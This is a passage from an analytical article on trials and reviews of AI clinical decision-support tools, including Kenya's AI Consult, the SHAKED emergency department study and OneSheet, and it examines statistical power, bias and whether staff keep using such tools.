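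The tool's effect on treatment failures might be small. If treatment errors cause half of all treatment failures and the tool prevents 13% of those errors, failures would fall by roughly 6.5%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 18.7. A trial would need about 176,000 patients in each arm to detect that difference, even before allowing for clustering.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which implies about 23% fewer failures. Even if errors caused every failure, preventing 13% of errors would reduce failures by only 13%. The reduction could be larger if the tool mainly prevented dangerous errors, and there is some evidence for this. In visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, clinicians in the 2025 rollout made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors. But chance is at least as plausible an explanation for the low odds ratio.

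The team designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The control group's rate was exactly the 2% they had assumed, although Agweyu and colleagues attribute the trial's limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected. The bigger problem was planning for the tool to halve that rate. To detect an odds ratio of 0.77 with 80% power, the trial would have needed about 20,000 patients in each arm, roughly four times as many as it had. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. That is close to the number needed to detect a similar reduction in hospital admissions and deaths, which are much rarer than treatment failures.

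Officers used only some of the advice, which would have weakened any effect further. During the rollout, managers ranked clinicians on how they responded to the tool, whereas the trial added no incentives to use it. The trial is therefore a better guide to the software's effects in ordinary use, but it may have tested a weaker intervention than the one that reduced errors.

Follow-up was also short. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy she thought had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and his case would have been counted as a success in a trial like this one. Finding high blood pressure or diabetes early can also prevent harm years later, but the trial found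 no sign that officers with the tool diagnosed either condition more often.

### Would a newer model do better?

Both the rollout and the trial used GPT-4o, which was already behind the best models when the trial ended and is now far behind. Penda chose it for the rollout because clinicians needed feedback before they moved on, and more capable reasoning models took longer to respond. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, since newer models are likely to reason better.

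A better model could catch errors that GPT-4o missed and raise fewer pointless alerts. Njeri found the recommendations helpful only about half the time, but seldom wrong. However, officers fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts, even though the panel judged more than 90% of them sound. Better advice alone would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Mateen is already working to bring AI Consult to health systems in other countries.

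## How often such tools help, and whether staff keep using them

The trials described earlier are unusually well documented, so they may not be typical. Systematic reviews, which search for every study that meets fixed criteria, give a better idea of how often tools help. In the newest reviews, tools often improved some step in care but seldom clearly improved patients' health.

*Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is an older review covering trials published up to October 2020. Four newer reviews cover narrower fields. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers heart disease, and *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers adults in intensive care. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*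 (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers warning systems elsewhere in the hospital, and *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) covers tools for GPs and their colleagues.

| Review | Field | Randomized trials | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | All of medicine | 65 | 40 (62%) succeeded on their primary outcome |
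| *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* | Heart disease | 31 | 22 (71%) succeeded on their primary outcome, usually a process measure |
| Munoz and colleagues | Intensive care | 10 | 8 improved at least one process measure; 2 reduced deaths |
| Yin and colleagues | Other hospital care | 28 | No clear effect of predictive warnings on deaths or transfers to intensive care |
| Jain and colleagues | Primary care | 6 | Mixed effects on care; no benefit in the two trials that measured patient outcomes |

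Most of the primary outcomes behind the 62% and 71% success rates were steps in care, and the trials tested very different tools, so the rates don't show that a new tool has a two-in-three chance of helping patients. Zhou and colleagues found the highest success rate, 82%, for deep learning, the method behind most image-reading software. All nine successes in that group came from software that assists with an endoscopy, for example by pointing out polyps on the video. The other two trials, on childhood cataracts and on emergency calls about cardiac arrest, failed. A doctor doing an endoscopy is already looking at the screen and can check a polyp at once, but a GP who receives a risk score can rarely check it so easily.

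Counting trials that improved "at least one" process measure also tends to overstate how often these tools help. A tool with no effect, tested on ten independent measures, has about a 22% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement on at least one of them.

### Few trials measure patients' health

Two trials in Jain and colleagues' review measured patient outcomes, but they are weak evidence for or against such tools. One tested a tool that summarized the records of children with asthma. Attacks occurred in 12% of children with the tool and 15% without it, but the trial had only 184 children, and detecting that difference would take about 2,000 in each arm. The other, SupportPrim, gave Norwegian physiotherapists suggestions based on similar past patients. About 55% of patients in each arm felt better after 12 weeks, but fewer patients with the tool had a clinically important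 improvement in function (60% versus 70%). The physiotherapists used the tool little, and mainly to support what they already did, so the worse result is hard to attribute to it. The AI Consult trial in Kenya, published too late for the review, also found no clear benefit for patients.

Some tools find more disease. In a trial of 22,641 patients, software that checked ordinary electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart raised new diagnoses from 1.6% to 2.1%, or one more for every 200 patients. A dementia score calculated from health records did not raise diagnoses by itself (10.3% with the score, 12.4% without), but diagnoses rose to 15.4% when clinics combined it with a questionnaire for patients. Neither trial showed that the people diagnosed were better off.

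Yin and colleagues estimate an odds ratio for death of 1.22 with predictive warnings on hospital wards (95% interval 0.61 to 2.31), a range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Their analysis drew on six trials with 13,716 observations, so it cannot have included CONCERN, which was more than four times that size and found fewer deaths. CONCERN may have been left out because the main analysis excluded hazard ratios, a different measure of effect. CONCERN may be an exception among warning tools, but this review is not strong evidence against its result.

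Studies with weaker designs report more favorable results. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review, pooled 11 studies of the standard vital-signs score and found 21% lower odds of death (95% interval, 6% to 34%). Eight of the 11 compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the score, with no control group. The New Jersey study of the Epic index has the same weakness.

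### Trial quality and staff workload

Reviewers rated only 17 of the 65 trials in Zhou and colleagues' review and 7 of the 31 cardiovascular trials at low risk of bias, meaning that a flaw in design or conduct was unlikely to have distorted the result. Fewer than half of the 65 reported an intention-to-treat analysis, so the results of many may exclude staff who ignored the tool.

Poor trial quality doesn't seem to explain most of the successes, at least in trials up to 2020. In Zhou and colleagues' figures for all types of tool, about 10 of the 17 trials at low risk of bias succeeded (59%), close to the overall rate of 62%. They stress that machine-learning tools other than deep learning succeeded in 71% of all trials but only 25% of those at low risk of bias. The published percentages imply that the 25% is one success in four trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

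Risk-of-bias ratings depend on who makes them. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, reviewed much the same field as Jain and colleagues and published in the same month. Three randomized trials appear in both reviews. Jain and colleagues rated all three as having "some concerns", while Naye and colleagues rated them at high risk of bias. The reviews share only four studies, out of ten in one and eleven in the other, because they define decision support differently.

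There is even less evidence about workload. Jain and colleagues found one relevant result, a survey within the asthma trial. The 28 of 42 clinicians who replied estimated that reviewing a child's record took 3.5 minutes with the tool and 11.3 without it, but nobody timed the reviews. Naye and colleagues found more consistent benefits for workflow than for patients, mainly in well-defined tasks such as screening and referral, but all 11 of their studies had a high, serious or critical risk of bias. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool or overrode it.

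### Trials that nobody sees

Publication bias arises when successful trials are more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. Suppose researchers run 100 trials and half of the tools work. If they publish 90% of the successes and half of the failures, a reviewer will find 45 successes among 70 published trials, a success rate of 64%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar rate, but it could also arise without publication bias.

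The newest reviews can't show whether small trials that failed went unpublished. If they did, the published small trials would report larger effects than the big ones. The usual test looks for this pattern, but it needs about ten comparable trials. Yin and colleagues had six for each main outcome, and Jain and colleagues had at most two. The cardiovascular review also did not assess publication bias, because it had too few studies.

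Failures do get published, but they may take longer. The OneSheet trial, described below, ended in May 2022 and its results appeared in November 2025, so a review that searched in 2024 would have missed them. Two or three delayed papers don't prove a pattern, but comparing trial registries with published results could show whether there is one.

Many tools in use have probably never had a trial, published or unpublished. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found 56 prediction models that health services had put into practice. Researchers had checked only 27% of them on data from outside the original source. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 paper on predictive AI, calls studies of impact "concerningly scarce," even for tools in routine use. The published trials cover tools whose owners were willing to risk a bad result, and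 those tools may well be better than average.

### Kidney disease in China: software on top of training

A trial at 30 Chinese primary care centers tested whether decision support for chronic kidney disease adds anything to training. According to HealthDay (2026), kidney specialists trained doctors at every center, and half of the centers also got software built into the health record. Over six months, the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis rose by 21.4 percentage points with the software and by 27.9 points without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cholesterol control and prescribing of two types of protective drug improved about equally in both groups. Blood pressure and long-term blood sugar did not improve.

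If the centers with software had been compared only with their own past, the tool would have looked very successful. Such comparisons can mislead when a launch combines software with teaching, as Penda's rollout of AI Consult and the New Jersey alerts both did. The investigators conclude that education and policy support are "foundational," but the trial can't prove that the training worked, because no center went without it. Some of the rise may have come from taking part in a study or from changes in policy.

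The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. It followed 3,055 patients, or about 102 per center. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, the design effect would be about 6, and those patients would provide as much information as roughly 500 independent ones, too few to reliably detect a gain of five percentage points. However, the results do not suggest a gain in diagnosis, where the centers without software did slightly better.

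The investigators suggest adding interruptive alerts and feedback that responds to what doctors do. The suicide-risk trial gives some reason to expect that such alerts would change doctors' behavior, but not that they would improve patients' health.

### OneSheet: a well-designed page that changed little

OneSheet is a page in the health record that gathers the information a primary care clinician needs to treat chronic pain, with shortcuts for ordering tests and drugs. Its developers designed it with clinicians. *Learning from Misses* (2025) reports a trial that randomized 137 clinicians at 25 American clinics to get access to the page or not. Clinicians with access had to open it themselves.

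With access to the tool, clinicians more often documented patients' goals (at 0.2 percentage points more visits), used a standard pain questionnaire (0.7 points more) and ordered urine drug tests (2.2 points more). They ordered naloxone less often (0.5 points fewer), and checks of the state's prescription database did not clearly change. Four of the five differences were statistically significant, but the largest amounts to one more urine test for every 45 visits, and the investigators judged none of the improvements clinically significant.

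An optional page can help only at visits where someone opens it. If clinicians opened it at 5% of visits and it raised drug testing by 20 percentage points at those visits, testing would rise by only one point overall. A better page would make little difference unless more clinicians opened it. The investigators also blame poor targeting of visits, limits on who could collect data and place orders, and policy changes during the pandemic and the opioid epidemic.

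The heart-failure alert in Colorado, also designed with clinicians, did change prescribing, but it appeared without staff asking for it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, similarly distinguishes tools built into the workflow from passive alerts. Its examples of built-in tools include one for pneumonia that was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days in a study of 6,848 patients. The distinction is useful, but patients also did better on wards with CONCERN's colored dot, which was passive, and reviewers who already know the results may be quicker to call a successful tool "embedded."

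### A diabetes calculator with a nurse behind it

At Premier Medical Associates, a group practice near Pittsburgh, nurses ran a calculator for patients with prediabetes while preparing their charts, then told clinicians the results at a morning meeting, so clinicians didn't have to open the tool themselves. The calculator uses 11 items from the patient's record to estimate the risk of type 2 diabetes within three years and how much a lifestyle program or the drug metformin would lower it. *EHR-based risk calculator reduces 3-year diabetes risk in patients with prediabetes* (McNulty, 2026) reports that 19.5% of patients whose clinicians had the calculator developed diabetes within three years, compared with 27.6% of similar patients at other practices in the same health system.

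Care changed as the designers intended. Before the launch, the practice had formally referred nobody to the local lifestyle program, and fewer than 5% of patients had a metformin prescription. Afterward, 74% of high-risk patients got a referral or a prescription, compared with 19% of those at intermediate risk and 8% of those at low risk. The tool came much closer than OneSheet to turning risk scores into action.

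The effect on diabetes is less certain. The researchers used propensity-score matching to pair patients who, based on their records, were about equally likely to be in the group with the tool. Matching can't account for anything missing from the records, such as patients' motivation or how well the practice was run. Premier was a high-performing practice, and all the comparison patients went elsewhere, so better overall care could explain part of the gap.

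The gap, 29% fewer cases, is also large given what was done. To produce that gap, a treatment that halves the risk would have to reach the people who account for nearly 60% of expected cases, and a referral helps only those who attend. The researchers suggest that discussing a personal risk may itself motivate patients. This is possible, but patients' confidence in estimating their own risk barely changed.

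The share of clinicians who felt confident estimating a patient's risk rose from 42% to 93%. They had used the tool in practice, and their favorable opinion fits with the change in referrals. It doesn't show that their estimates were accurate without the calculator.

### Four weeks in an emergency department

A trial usually reports average use, which can hide a steep decline. SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several large language models, was tested for four weeks in a busy emergency department, in the kind of early live evaluation that DECIDE-AI covers. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the results published in Nature Medicine, reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over the study and that each additional hour on shift lowered a doctor's odds of opening the system by 28%.

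The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. The typical stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9 minutes shorter with the system, but that difference could be due to chance. Poor advice apparently doesn't explain the lack of a clear benefit, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate.

The hourly odds ratio of 0.72 implies a steep drop in use over a shift. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening the system at the start of a shift has odds of 1.5. After four hours the odds are 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or 0.40, which is a 29% chance. After eight hours the chance is about 10%, if the same ratio holds throughout.

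Yesil attributes the decline over the study to fatigue during shifts. But shifts presumably didn't get longer between the first week and the fourth, so tiredness late in a shift can't by itself explain a fall from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the system was worth using. The second explanation has some support, because doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98). Even the drop within shifts may not be due to fatigue, since doctors near the end of a shift often take fewer new patients and have fewer decisions left to make.

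These explanations call for different remedies. A tired doctor needs a tool that takes fewer clicks, but a doctor who has learned to use the tool selectively may need no remedy. Researchers could begin to separate the explanations by comparing use in the first hours of shifts from week to week, and by counting only patients for whom the doctor still had a decision to make.

Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed 23 emergency department studies and linked adoption more closely to health record integration, workflow fit and clinicians' involvement than to a model's accuracy. This agrees with SHAKED. But only 8 of the 20 studies with evaluation results tested a tool live or prospectively, so the review provides little evidence on how use changes over time.

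Use of a tool doesn't always fall over time. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, use of the first version of AI Consult grew over eight months, whereas most Welsh practices stopped using PRISM once payments ended. A four-week study can't show whether a hospital's own staff will be using a tool more or will have stopped using it in the second year.

### Predicting which clinics will use a tool

In *Developing and validating predictive models of electronic health record tool adoption*, Marino, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) tried to predict adoption before a tool's launch. They studied 310 American community health centers that in November 2018 received a tool for tracking cervical cancer screening. The only training was a document explaining how to use the tool.

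In the next 12 months, 19.4% of the clinics, or about 60, adopted the tool, meaning that they used it at least once. About 49 of these were still using it toward the end of the year, so far more clinics never tried the tool than stopped using it. Those that adopted it used it 360 times on average, with a standard deviation of 1,027, so a few of them must have accounted for much of the use.

The team fitted a model to 217 of the clinics to predict adoption and sustained use from 23 facts about each clinic, such as its location, number of visits and the makeup of its patient population. On the other 93 clinics, the model's C statistic was 0.89 for adoption (95% interval 0.80 to 0.98) and 0.95 for sustained use. Clinics with more visits and more years on the health record system were more likely to adopt the tool.

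These C statistics are impressive, but partly because the prediction task was easy. School-based clinics made up 28% of the sample, and most of their patients are too young for cervical screening. If none of those clinics adopted the tool, predicting adoption only from whether a clinic was in a school would give a C statistic of 0.67. Managers already know that school clinics don't need the tool, so it would be more useful to predict which of the remaining clinics will ignore it. The model would probably be less accurate among those clinics alone. All 310 clinics also shared one record system and one tool, so the model may not work for other systems or tools.

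Marino and colleagues propose using such predictions to direct extra support to clinics that are unlikely to adopt a tool without it. A trial could test this by randomizing those clinics to extra support or none. The 23 inputs to the predictions did not include staff opinions. A short survey of staff before launch would show whether adding their opinions of a tool improves the prediction of who will use it.
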